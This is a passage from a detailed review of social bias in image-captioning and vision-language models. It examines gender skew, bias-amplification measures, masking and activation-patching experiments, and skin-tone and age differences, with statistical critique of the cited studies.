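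For ViLBERT, the standard error is √(0.693 × 0.307 / 1,013), or 1.4 percentage points. The largest gap in the counted column is 3.2 points, between ViLBERT and BLIP-2. The standard error of that gap is √(1.4² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 7 points and includes zero. Based on a chi-square test, if all four models had the same underlying skew, differences at least as large as those observed would occur about 45% of the time.

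The other three captioners are in the same range, from 66.0% for the transformer to 67.7% for AoANet. All seven systems are within about three points of each other, despite having very different designs and training data.

This doesn't prove that the models are equally skewed. The formula treats the captions as independent samples, but the models all described the same pictures and probably often chose the same word. Comparing the models picture by picture would remove much of the shared variation and might reveal a small real difference, but it would require the individual captions, not just the totals.

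In the guessed column, ViLBERT and BLIP-2 differ by 9.0 points, with a confidence interval from 4 to 14, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps between neighbouring models are only 2 to 4 points, with standard errors of about 2. The guesses therefore support a difference between the highest and lowest models, but not the exact order of all four.

### What the guesses measure

Suppose BLIP-2 correctly writes "a woman riding a skateboard". The estimation hides "woman" and records a man if the remaining words and the detected skateboard favour "man". The guessed skew therefore measures how masculine the rest of a model's captions, together with the objects in the pictures, are according to the scores from GPT-2 and Sentence-BERT, rather than which gender the model mentions.

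LIC also hides the gender words, but its main classifier starts from random weights, while the Gender Score depends on two pretrained models. Sabir and Padró acknowledge that these models have their own biases, which can affect the result.

They also ran two baselines that did not use the pictures. In one, GPT-2 alone chose between "man" and "woman" for each caption. In the other, BERT filled in the hidden word.

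| Model | Skew, counted | Gender Score guesses | GPT-2 guesses, no picture | BERT guesses, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 69.3% | 76.6% | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| OSCAR | 67.4% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| BLIP | 66.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 66.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 74.8% |

GPT-2 alone ranks the models in the same order as the Gender Score. Adding the objects to the calculation raises the skew by 1 point for ViLBERT and lowers it by 1 to 3 points for the others. Much of the ranking therefore comes from the wording of the captions and GPT-2's tendencies.

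With BERT as the guesser, BLIP-2 moves from least male-leaning to second most, and the gap between the highest and lowest models shrinks to 3 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Whether BLIP-2 has the least male-leaning captions therefore depends on which language model does the guessing. ViLBERT is the most male-leaning in every column, but all four columns use the same captions, so they are not independent evidence.

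The totals also don't match. ViLBERT's captions contain 1,013 gender words, but the Gender Score produced only 687 guesses for them, and the other models also lost about 30% of their cases. Sabir and Padró don't explain what happened to the rest. The number of women fell by 48% for ViLBERT and 33% for BLIP-2, more sharply than the number of men, and this accounts for most of the spread in the guessed column. Some captions probably switched from "woman" to "man", while others dropped out, but the totals don't show how many did each. If the lost captions were mostly about women, the guessed skew is too high.

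Sabir and Padró say that their Gender Score measures gender bias more accurately than counting, especially when a person's gender isn't obvious or when the captioner chose the gender word based on an object. They support this with examples, including one in which someone is sitting on a couch with two laptops. BERT favours "woman" because of the word "couch", while the Gender Score gives 0.25 to both genders. A balanced score seems sensible here, but to show that it is more accurate they would have to compare the guesses with annotated genders, which the study doesn't do.

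The paper reports that the score works badly in some cases. Words that aren't objects can dominate it, as in a tennis picture where "sitting" and "holding" pulled the result towards "woman". Objects that the classifier wrongly detects also distort the score. When the similarity is zero or negative, the method uses GPT-2 alone.

The similarity values can also be unreliable. In the 2022 work, Sabir and colleagues found a low similarity between "paddle" and "a man riding a surfboard on a wave", although the two are clearly related. The model they used had learned to compare whole sentences with each other, not with single words. They responded by using several objects per picture.

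### Skateboards, kitchens, motorcycles and baseball

The overall skew can hide large differences between objects. Sabir and Padró report the share of men in captions for four objects or scenes. The first figure in each cell comes from counting and the second from the Gender Score.

| Model | Skateboard | Kitchen | Motorcycle | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
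| OSCAR | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.83 |
| BLIP | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.89 |

All four models almost always pair skateboards with men, and they pair motorcycles with men in more than four captions out of five. The two measures agree closely for these objects, which Sabir and Padró take as support for their score. But the ratios probably still depend heavily on how many captions use each word, because the two scores for a single caption are rarely far enough apart to produce a ratio of 0.96.

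Women appear in kitchen captions more often than the overall figures would suggest. Men make up about two-thirds of all the gender words these models write, but only 47% to 58% of those in kitchen captions when the words are counted. Wang and Russakovsky made the same point about ovens. The two measures also disagree about kitchens. For OSCAR, counting gives 58% men and the Gender Score gives 42%, while for ViLBERT the Gender Score gives a higher share of men than counting does.

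Baseball varies most, from 0.66 for ViLBERT to 0.97 for BLIP. ViLBERT has the lowest share here despite having the highest skew overall. The study doesn't give the number of captions used to calculate each ratio. Captions of baseball pictures can use gender-neutral words such as "batter" or "player", so the counts may be small. If only ten of a model's baseball captions named a gender, changing one would move its share by ten percentage points.

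An appendix lists average scores for 45 randomly selected objects, based on captions from the plain transformer. For 31 of them, the scores for "man" and "woman" differ by no more than 0.03. The exceptions include "soccer ball" (0.57 for "man", 0.49 for "woman") and "restaurant" (0.28 and 0.37). This fits the conclusion that few objects lean strongly toward one gender, although the scores are again close partly because the compared captions differ in one word.

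We don't have the gender ratio in the human captions for any of the four objects, so we can't tell whether a model that writes "man" in 96% of its skateboard captions is exaggerating the skew in those captions or copying it.

### Do the models exaggerate the skew in human captions?

All four models have a lower gender skew than the human captions of the test pictures, which have a skew of 76% (930 to 291). ViLBERT is the closest to the human captions, with a gap of 7 points and a standard error of 1.9, so the difference is probably not chance. These overall counts suggest the opposite of what Burns and colleagues wrote in 2018, that captioning models tend to exaggerate biases in their training data.

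All four models wrote "man" less often than the human figure and "woman" more often:

| Model | "man", compared with the human count | "woman", compared with the human count |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| OSCAR | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| BLIP | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.75 | 1.22 |

Sabir and Padró report nearly the same ratios under the heading "leakage", by which they mean that objects influence the gender a model predicts, for instance when it associates women with food. (Their values of 0.93 for OSCAR's "man" and 0.73 for BLIP-2's don't match their counts.) But the ratios contain no information about objects and only show that the models' totals differ from the human ones.

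Whether the models reduce the skew depends on how Sabir and Padró arrived at 930 and 291. They say only that the ground truth is an average of five human "bias ratios", one for each caption of a picture. An average of ratios can't produce two whole numbers of this size, so they must have used some other step.

They may have averaged the counts from the five sets of captions, which would make the comparison with the models fair. Or they may have used the labelling rule from *Men Also Like Shopping*, which gave Burns and colleagues a similar ratio. That rule raises the ratio by dropping pictures that show both a man and a woman. Suppose people mention a man in 1,000 pictures and a woman in 450, with 175 pictures in both groups. The ratio is 2.2 to one if every picture counts, and three to one (825 to 275) if the shared pictures are dropped.

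If the human counts leave out shared pictures and the model counts include them, that alone will make the human skew look higher. But this probably can't explain the whole gap. OSCAR would reach 76% in the same way only if about 210 of its captions, half of those with "woman", mentioned both a man and a woman.

Other evidence also suggests that the human figure is the unusual one. In the annotations by Zhao and colleagues, the share of men is 67% counting people and 69% counting pictures, which is almost exactly the range of the four models. Hirota and colleagues measured a man-to-woman ratio of 2.06 for OSCAR, and Sabir and Padró's counts give 2.07. These two ratios are so close partly by luck, because the studies used different test pictures, but the match makes a large error in the model counts less likely.

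The models seem to understate the share of men by 7 to 10 points compared with human-written captions, but they roughly match the share annotators saw in the images. Neither comparison supports the claim that these models exaggerate how often men appear.

The guesses, which Sabir and Padró call "amplified" results, don't support it either. Three of the four models are below 76% there too, and ViLBERT is only just above it. A fair test would also require running the same guessing procedure on the human captions.

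A model can exaggerate the associations between gender and other content even when its overall gender skew is accurate. For example, OSCAR has a positive LIC, although its gender skew is close to that of the annotated pictures.

### The captioner that writes "person"

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), by researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Adobe, describes the captioner trained with CLIP. The researchers wanted captions that distinguish a picture from others. Human-written captions often mention only the most prominent objects, so a model that imitates them tends to leave out details.

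The model is a transformer that first trains on human captions for 15 epochs. It then trains for another 25 with reinforcement learning, where the reward for a caption c of picture I is its CLIPScore:

R(I, c) = 2.5 × max(cos(I, c), 0)

Here cos(I, c) is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image I and the caption c. Training follows the self-critical method of Rennie and colleagues, but uses a beam-search caption instead of a sampled one.

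With this reward alone, the captions were detailed but ungrammatical, with repeated words and stray fragments at the end. The researchers added a reward for grammar in a second version. For this, they trained a small network to tell human captions from copies with shuffled, repeated or missing words. A third version combined CLIPScore with CIDEr. They tested all the versions on the COCO test images with a beam size of five. The last column shows how often a CLIP model picked the right image from the caption.

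| Training after the first stage | CIDEr | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% |
| CLIPScore and CIDEr | 124.6 | 24.4% |

Human captions scored 29.5% on the same picture search. CLIP supplied both the reward and the test, so the high figures partly reflect training for the test. But human judges also preferred the version with the grammar reward, choosing it in 51% of comparisons and the CIDEr version in 31%, with the rest tied.

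Sabir and Padró first considered the grammar version, but found that its captions often used words such as "person" and "guy" instead of stating a gender. (Most lists count "guy" as a man-word, so not all of these captions were neutral.) They instead used the version with CLIPScore and CIDEr, which has a counted skew of 66.9% and a guessed skew of 68.1%, close to those of BLIP and BLIP-2.

This comparison is weak evidence about how a CLIP reward affects gender skew. The chosen version has almost the same CIDEr score as the one trained on CIDEr alone, so its captions are probably quite conventional. The comparison left out the version whose captions had changed most. Qiu and colleagues found slightly more gender errors after training another model on CLIPScore, but errors can increase without changing the skew.

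Including the grammar version would also have shown a weakness of gender skew as a measure. If a model replaces half of its uses of both "man" and "woman" with "person", its skew stays the same, even though the model names a gender half as often.

The four main models differ more clearly in how often they mention gender than in gender skew. If the counts cover all 5,000 captions, and few captions mention both a man and a woman, OSCAR used "man" or "woman" in about 25% of its captions, BLIP in 23%, BLIP-2 in 21% and ViLBERT in 20%. The gap between OSCAR and BLIP-2 is 4.1 percentage points, almost five times its standard error. If the counts leave out other gendered words, such as "boy" or "lady", differences in how often the models use those words may explain some of the gap. Xiang and colleagues' reveal rates directly measure how often captions mention gender, but only for newer models.

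## Does the bias come from the data, the picture or the language model?

A model might caption the umbrella photograph "a woman with an umbrella and a handbag" for several reasons. Its training captions may mention handbags mostly with women, the picture may show a handbag, or the language model may tend to put "handbag" after "woman". These sources are hard to separate because the model learned from data both how to interpret pictures and which words to choose. Researchers try to separate them by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. They have done this with OSCAR and BLIP, but apparently not with ViLBERT or BLIP-2.

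### Hiding the person and the object

In a 2022 study, Hirota and colleagues gave OSCAR and SAT, an older captioner, COCO pictures with the person hidden, the object most strongly tied to one gender hidden, or both. They calculated LIC_M, the classifier's score on captions with the gender words masked, which should be 25 if the captions contain no clue to gender.

| What the model could see | OSCAR | SAT |
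|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 48.5 | 44.4 |
| Everything except the object | 46.2 | 42.9 |
| Everything except the person | 39.7 | 39.1 |
| Everything except both | 39.0 | 37.2 |

Hiding the person lowered OSCAR's score by 8.8 points, while hiding the object lowered it by 2.3. Part of the first drop may have little to do with stereotypes, because hiding the person also hides their clothes, which makes the model less likely to mention a dress, for example.

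With both the person and the objects hidden, OSCAR's score was still 14 points above 25, which is 60% of the original excess. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the language model produces a large part of the bias. In one example, they hid a man and his bicycle, and the classifier still rated the caption as strongly male.

### What else could explain the remaining 14 points

Language habits alone can't raise this score. If OSCAR received no image and wrote "a man riding a skateboard" every time, the captions for men and women would be identical, and the classifier would be right only half the time. Captions help the classifier only if they vary with the person's actual gender. When the person is hidden, information about gender has to come from something else in the model's input.

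A model's learned word associations can still make a gender clue easier to detect. For example, OSCAR might predict "man" from an office scene and then add a tie that isn't visible. But the clue starts in the picture, and the experiment left many clues there because it hid only one object.

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) tested whether such clues reveal gender. Classifiers could still predict gender better than chance after the researchers hid the person's appearance, even when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another. The remaining clues included the person's location and the background.

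The hiding was also incomplete. For SAT, Hirota and colleagues covered the exact outline of the person, which leaves the person's shape and position visible. For OSCAR, they removed the features of every region whose box overlapped the person's box by more than 50%, so smaller boxes, such as one around a tie, may have stayed. They don't mention removing OSCAR's object tags, which could include "tie" or even "man".

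An overconfident classifier could also account for part of the remainder. Reporting its accuracy alongside LIC_M would help to rule this out.

Human captions scored 39.3 when their vocabulary was aligned with OSCAR's, about the same as OSCAR's captions when the person and object were hidden. Hiding the person and object therefore removed roughly all of OSCAR's amplification, meaning the bias beyond that in human captions. This suggests that the amplification depends mostly on the part of the picture that shows the person.

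The gender word would be a better place to look for language habits, but LIC masks it. As Nair and colleagues gradually hid the people in images given to BLIP, its choice of gender word depended more on the surroundings. This is more direct evidence that a captioner relies on learned associations when the person isn't visible, but it doesn't show which part of BLIP holds those associations, because its image and text parts are trained together.

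### Does bias carry over from pretraining?

The gender associations could come from pretraining or from later fine-tuning for a task. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) compared the two stages in LXMERT (which, like ViLBERT, has separate image and text streams), ALBEF and BLIP.

To measure bias after pretraining, they hid the gender words in captions and had the model fill them in. They then used Wang and Russakovsky's directional formula to test whether common nouns such as "skateboard" influenced the predicted gender more than the data justified. They did this only for LXMERT and ALBEF, which learn by filling in hidden words.

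After fine-tuning, they tested all three models on answering questions about pictures, judging whether a sentence fits a pair of pictures, and matching pictures with captions. None of these tasks involved writing captions.

They also pretrained each model for one more epoch (a full pass through a dataset) on text with gender-neutral words, such as "person" for "woman" and "sibling" for "sister". They gradually raised the chance of a neutral caption from 15% at the start to 100% at the end, because they thought a sudden switch could make a model forget what it had learned. As a control, they ran an extra epoch with the original text.

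On COCO, the extra epoch on neutral captions moved the original LXMERT's amplification score from −0.036 to −0.001. A negative score means that the model ties gender to objects less strongly than the data do, so the change brought LXMERT closer to the data's level of bias. LXMERT also filled in neutral words, which the test counts as correct, 37% of the time, up from about 20%. The results for ALBEF were mixed. The larger version's score moved from −0.074 to −0.052 after training on neutral COCO captions, but to −0.079 after training on neutral web captions.

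These changes had no consistent effect after fine-tuning. For questions about women in VQAv2, a standard question-answering test, LXMERT scored −0.050 without the neutral epoch and −0.054 with it, and its scores varied by 0.003 to 0.005 between runs. On GQA, another question-answering test, amplification fell for an ALBEF model and rose for BLIP. Cabello and colleagues conclude that amplification in pretraining is independent of amplification after fine-tuning.

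The evidence for full independence is limited. The pretraining score measures how objects influence the predicted gender, while the question-answering score measures how gender influences the answer. These two effects can differ even within one model at one stage. Most results come from single training runs, and BLIP has no pretraining score. The study does show that a large change in the first score can leave the second unchanged.

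Cabello and colleagues also compared how well each model performed on examples about men, women and people of unstated gender. For BLIP, the gap between the best and worst group changed as follows:

| Task | Gap before the neutral epoch | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, VQAv2 | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Questions, GQA | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Sentences about two pictures, NLVR2 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Finding the picture for a caption | 6.2 | 5.8 |
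| Finding the caption for a picture | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Overall, the paper finds that neutral text reduces gaps on VQAv2 and on retrieval for most models. BLIP's gaps also shrink on VQAv2 and image retrieval, but only slightly. The large increase in BLIP's gap on NLVR2 comes from a few examples, as it got four more of the 99 sentences about women wrong and two more of the 91 about men right.

When the researchers searched for pictures with gender-neutral captions, all the models returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, with or without the neutral epoch. The test set contained 1.7 times as many men as women, so most of this difference reflects the available pictures.

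These results are hard to apply to captioning. Fine-tuning a captioner on COCO trains it on thousands of captions with "man" and "woman", which could quickly undo the effect of the neutral epoch. The study also leaves models with a frozen language model, such as BLIP-2, to future work.

### Training on generated pictures

Another way to look for the source of the bias is to replace the training pictures and keep the captions. Chen, Hirota and colleagues did this in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) because they worried about a feedback loop in which biased generated pictures end up in the training data of later models.

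Researchers used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make new pictures from COCO's captions. They replaced a growing share of the training photographs with these pictures and trained two captioners on the resulting mixes. One, ClipCap, passes CLIP's image features to a language model, and the other is a transformer with an image encoder and a text decoder. They tested both on real photographs.

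| Share of generated pictures | ClipCap: LIC | ClipCap: gender error | ClipCap: CIDEr | Transformer: LIC | Transformer: gender error | Transformer: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 5.0% | 105.0 | 3.6 | 11.0% | 92.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.7% | 105.1 | 7.6 | 12.1% | 92.1 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 4.8% | 104.5 | 6.1 | 14.6% | 88.7 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 4.5% | 104.1 | 5.3 | 10.7% | 88.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 4.6% | 102.4 | 3.9 | 11.1% | 87.7 |
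| 100% | 3.5 | 4.1% | 84.6 | 2.2 | 13.2% | 70.3 |

Neither measure of gender bias rises steadily with the share of generated pictures. Caption quality changes little until all the pictures are generated. The only sign that generated pictures amplify bias is in skin tone, where ClipCap's LIC rose from 1.1 at the lowest share to 3.1 at the highest, but the transformer's was 2.2 at both.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of a trend. The biases in the generated pictures may resemble those already in COCO, and Stable Diffusion often blurs faces, which makes gender harder to learn. Their results with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, were also mixed. In one picture search, the gap between men and women shrank as the share of generated pictures grew, but the gap between age groups widened.

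The stable gender scores fit with the captions being the main source of bias, because the captions stayed the same. But the new pictures were made from those captions. A caption about a man on a skateboard produces a picture of a man on a skateboard, so the swap mostly preserves which people appear with which objects. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the text. It also doesn't cover the reverse case, in which a model writes new captions for real pictures, and that case matters more for BLIP and BLIP-2.

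### Example captions in the prompt

With newer models, researchers can change the text and pictures in the prompt without retraining. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues put up to eight example pictures with captions before the test picture. The model's weights and the test picture stayed the same, so any shift in gender errors had to come from the examples.

In captioning, the shifts were small. Without examples, Phi-3.5-vision's error rate on COCO was 0.1 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples of men, it was 1.9 points higher for women, and after eight examples of women, it was 2.1 points higher for men. Male examples shifted five of the six models towards more errors on women, and female examples shifted four of them the other way.

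The effect was far larger in the pronoun test, where a model has to choose between "his" and "her". Eight examples of women changed MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate from 27.5 points higher for women to 27.2 points higher for men. When a second person was in the picture, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after examples of men, but for only 9.7% after examples of women. In question answering, where the answers rarely depend on gendered words, the examples barely changed the gap between women and men.

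Each picture in the captioning test showed one person whose gender was clear to both caption writers and annotators. Unlike the pronoun test, the captioning test also allowed a neutral word. This suggests that the surrounding text has the most influence when the model has to use a gendered word and doesn't use the picture reliably.

The example pictures also affect the bias. Xiang and colleagues replaced the example photographs with synthetic ones and kept the captions. With eight examples of women, this swap reduced Phi-3.5-vision's error gap from 2.5 to 1.6 points among captions that named a gender. The gap shrank for most of the four models tested, though many of the changes were a few tenths of a point or less.

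An imbalanced dataset can also bias a model through the examples in its prompt. When the researchers chose the examples most similar to the test picture from a pool with twice as many men as women, Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 2.3 to 2.4 points higher for women, a slightly larger gap than with examples of men only. Balancing the pool removed only part of the effect, because the most similar examples could still be mostly of one gender.

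### Replacing activations inside the model

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, looked for the layers that matter most when a model processes gender. Activations are the numbers that a layer passes on to the next. The experiment, published in September 2026, works like this:

1. Ask the model about a photograph of, say, a female nurse: "Is there a female nurse in the photo?"
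2. Ask again with "male" in place of "female". The change in the model's preference for "yes" is the total effect.
3. Repeat the second question, but at one layer, blend in the activations from the first question. In the main tests, these made up 40% of the mixture.
4. Measure how much this changes the answer, as a share of the total effect.

They tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP in two sizes each, along with MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5. InstructBLIP is the closest to BLIP-2, since it adds instruction training to the same design with a query transformer. These are some of the results on COCO:

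| Model | Share of the effect, last language layer tested | Share of the effect, vision layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 28% | 24% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 60% | 48% |
| InstructBLIP, 7 billion | 27% | about 0% |
| InstructBLIP, 13 billion | 18% | about 0% |

(The shares for different layers overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.)

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the output is most sensitive to changes in the language layers. This is weak evidence that the bias comes from those layers, because the experiment changes a word in the question but not the picture. The vision encoders in LLaVA and InstructBLIP receive only the picture, so their activations should be the same for both versions of the question, and replacing them should have no effect. InstructBLIP's results fit this, but it is unclear why LLaVA's don't.

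A large total effect can also come from recognising gender correctly, not only from bias. If the photograph shows a female nurse, for example, the correct answers are "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

The pattern also depends on the prompt. When the question to InstructBLIP named no occupation, the vision layers had the larger effect. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5, the researchers weakened six layers one at a time and measured the change in a bias score. A layer's sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.33) with this change. Weakening the middle language layer by 30% changed the score by 0.003, although it was the second most sensitive of the six. Weakening the first vision layer changed the score by 0.183, but the researchers warn that this may only reflect damage to the model's ability to process images.

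An earlier study of this kind, *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024), found the opposite. It examined GLIP, a model that detects objects named in a text. GLIP falsely detected pets and most indoor objects more often in pictures of women, and vehicles and other outdoor objects more often in pictures of men. Image features contributed more to this bias than text features. However, the text was only a list of object names, so it was unlikely to contribute much. The results of both studies therefore depend as much on the task as on where a captioner's bias comes from.

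### Weighing the three sources

Of the three possible sources, training data has the broadest evidence. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in this web dataset by perceived gender and counted what appeared with them. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. BLIP and BLIP-2 also learned from LAION-400M pictures, so similar associations could have reached their captions. The study shows a correlation and didn't test captioning, but such a close match would be surprising if the data had little effect on the bias.

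The picture determines which of these associations can appear in a caption. In OSCAR, hiding the person removed most of the amplification, and the background could account for some of the rest. Hirota and colleagues found in a 2025 study of benchmarks that small edits to objects and backgrounds also changed newer models' bias scores.

The evidence that the language model is a separate source of bias is weaker than the 2022 masking study suggests. Xiang and colleagues show that surrounding examples can change a gendered word while the test picture stays the same, but the effect on captions of clear pictures was small. For OSCAR and BLIP, assigning the bias to the language part alone may not make sense, because that part learned to write captions together with the image features.

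BLIP-2 differs from the other models because its language model was trained only on text and stayed frozen. It has versions with OPT and with FlanT5, so researchers could give both the same photographs, with the people and their surroundings hidden to different degrees, and count the gender words in the captions. If the two versions used different gender words as more of the photograph was hidden, the language model would be a likely cause. However, each version also has its own query transformer, so this test would not completely isolate the language model.

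## What other social biases appear in the captions?

Captions also differ with the skin tone, race and age of the people in a picture, but there is less evidence on this than on gender. Researchers found mostly small differences by skin tone in OSCAR's captions, and they don't seem to have tested ViLBERT, BLIP or BLIP-2 for them. Newer models write longer descriptions and mention race more, mainly for people who aren't white.

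### Skin tone in COCO captions

For the 2021 annotations of COCO, Zhao and colleagues also had workers rate each person's skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. They grouped the three lightest steps as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Based on the largest person in each picture, 64.6% of the pictures are labeled lighter and 7.0% darker. Only 226 of the 15,762 pictures (1.4%) show a darker-skinned woman, which is too few to say much about how captions describe this group.

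COCO's caption writers mentioned race rarely and unevenly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the writers used a racial term for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white. In about a quarter of the captions that called someone white, the writer also mentioned a person of another race.

Zhao and colleagues then trained six captioners on COCO: three older designs (FC, Att2in and DiscCap) and three that were new at the time (Transformer, AoANet and OSCAR). OSCAR's captions contained no racial terms. Transformer used racial or cultural terms for 14 pictures, ten of which had no such terms in their human captions. In two examples, it wrongly used "Indian" and "Mexican". All three newer models also produced some offensive language.

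The researchers compared caption quality on 10,969 pictures with a clear skin-tone label. OSCAR's CIDEr score was 3.0 points higher for pictures of lighter-skinned people, a small gap for a model that scores over 120 on COCO. SPICE, which measures whether a caption names the right objects, attributes and relations, showed no real gap for any model. The CIDEr gap may also come from the scenes, because darker-skinned people appeared more often with outdoor objects and further from the centre of the picture.

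The researchers therefore repeated the other comparisons on matched pictures. They blanked out the people, paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with the most similar picture of a lighter-skinned one, and kept the best-matched 40% of the pairs, which gave 876 pictures. With the people hidden, an image classifier could not tell the two groups apart, so any difference in the captions was unlikely to come from the scene.

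| Captions | CIDEr gap, all pictures | Sentiment gap | Telling groups apart by meaning | Telling groups apart by word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | n/a | 1.5 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| FC | −0.8 | 1.0 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| Att2in | 2.7 | 0.3 | 55.3 | 62.8 |
| DiscCap | 0.6 | 0.9 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| Transformer | 3.2 | 0.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| AoANet | 1.9 | 1.0 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
| OSCAR | 3.0 | 0.6 | 54.0 | 64.4 |

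(Positive gaps mean higher scores for lighter-skinned people. Sentiment runs from −100 to 100. In the last two columns, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.)

Human captions were slightly more positive about lighter-skinned people. The models' captions were more neutral overall, so they showed a smaller gap. A classifier that used the meaning of whole sentences also did much better with human captions, perhaps partly because the researchers left racial terms in for this test.

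Word choice was the only measure on which the models' captions differed more than human captions did. In AoANet's captions, for example, "road" was more strongly associated with darker-skinned people than "street" was, although the scenes looked alike. This difference is harmless in itself, but the researchers worry that words with a racial connotation could follow the same pattern.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias appears to be increasing in newer captioners, but the evidence is mixed. The three newer models have a larger average CIDEr gap than the older ones (2.7 against 0.8) and a higher word-choice score (66.1 against 63.9). But the two groups have the same average sentiment gap and nearly the same scores for meaning. The word-choice test used only 176 pictures, and the margins of error are mostly as large as the differences. OSCAR also scores lower on word choice than FC, a much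 simpler model. The researchers suggest that OSCAR's more varied pretraining data may have helped, but they didn't test this.

### LIC for skin tone

Hirota and colleagues (2022) also calculated LIC, their classifier-based measure of bias amplification, for skin tone. OSCAR scored 5.9 for skin tone and 9.2 for gender. All nine captioners scored above zero for skin tone, from 4.5 for SAT to 8.6 for Att2in. OSCAR and Transformer (6.1) scored lower than the older FC, Att2in and UpDn (7.6 to 8.6), which is further evidence against a steady rise in bias amplification in newer models.

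Captions reveal much less about skin tone than about gender. The classifier's average score on generated captions was 33.7 for skin tone and 47.0 for gender, where 25 means the captions give no clue. One likely reason is that captions seldom mention race, while mentions of clothes such as a dress or a tie are strong clues to gender even after the gender words are masked. The classifier also had only a third as many captions to learn from for skin tone, so it may have missed some clues.

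The amplification is not much smaller for skin tone, though, because human captions also reveal less about skin tone, with scores of about 27 compared with 39 for gender. Subtracting these from the scores for generated captions gives an average LIC of 6.8 for skin tone and 7.9 for gender, and NIC, Att2in and NIC+ amplify skin tone bias more than gender bias. These comparisons are rough because the scores for generated captions varied by one to three points between runs, and the test set had only 220 pictures.

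### Who appears in web pictures

COCO is small compared with the web data used for pretraining. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) examines Conceptual Captions, which was used to train both ViLBERT and OSCAR. Its PHASE annotations cover 35,347 people in 18,889 images. Three workers judged each person's apparent age, gender, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity.

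Men make up 63.6% of the people in the set, and white people make up 62.5%. There are 13,651 white men but only 823 Black women. About 43% of the women are posing, compared with 21% of the men, and 5% of the women are doing sports, compared with 27% of the men.

COCO appears less balanced than Conceptual Captions when groups are compared by ratio. Lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by 7.5 to one in COCO and 5.1 to one in Conceptual Captions, and the ratio of men to women is 2.0 in COCO and 1.8 in Conceptual Captions. Garcia and colleagues conclude the opposite because the shares of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people differ by 53 percentage points in COCO and 64 in Conceptual Captions. COCO's percentage gaps are smaller because far more of its people have no clear label.

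The researchers also tested two captioners trained on Conceptual Captions, OFA and ClipCap. For LIC, they masked words that state age or gender. They scored the classifier by plain accuracy, unlike in the 2022 study, so the LIC values from the two studies can't be compared directly.

| Attribute | Guessing | Accuracy, OFA | Accuracy, ClipCap | LIC, OFA | LIC, ClipCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25.0% | 61.1% | 57.4% | 7.9 | 6.2 |
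| Gender | 50.0% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Skin tone | 50.0% | 60.6% | 68.0% | −2.4 | 6.2 |
| Ethnicity | 14.3% | 22.6% | 24.8% | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Age has the highest LIC for OFA and ties with skin tone for ClipCap. Some of the clues to age are accurate, since children and retired people often do different things from working adults. A classifier could already predict age from human captions with more than 50% accuracy. Most of the other LIC values are no larger than the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence of amplification.

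PHASE doesn't show how the quality of generated captions varies by group. Its closest test used CLIP to find each picture's original caption among all those in the validation set. CLIP ranked the right caption first for 44% of pictures of children and 45% of pictures of people over 64, but only 27% of pictures of adults aged 30 to 64. These adults are more common in the set, so their captions may be harder to tell apart. The gaps by gender (32.0% for men, 30.6% for women) and skin tone (30.2% for lighter, 31.1% for darker) were small.

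### Pronouns for people at work

Stereotypes about occupations combine gender with social role. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) tested them with 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. As in Xiang and colleagues' later pronoun test, a captioning model had to choose between "his" and "her" after a phrase such as "The doctor and". The correct pronoun matches the doctor's apparent gender.

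| People in the picture | BLIP-2, correct | BLIP-2, men minus women | GIT, correct | GIT, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 92% | −9 points | 96% | −7 points |
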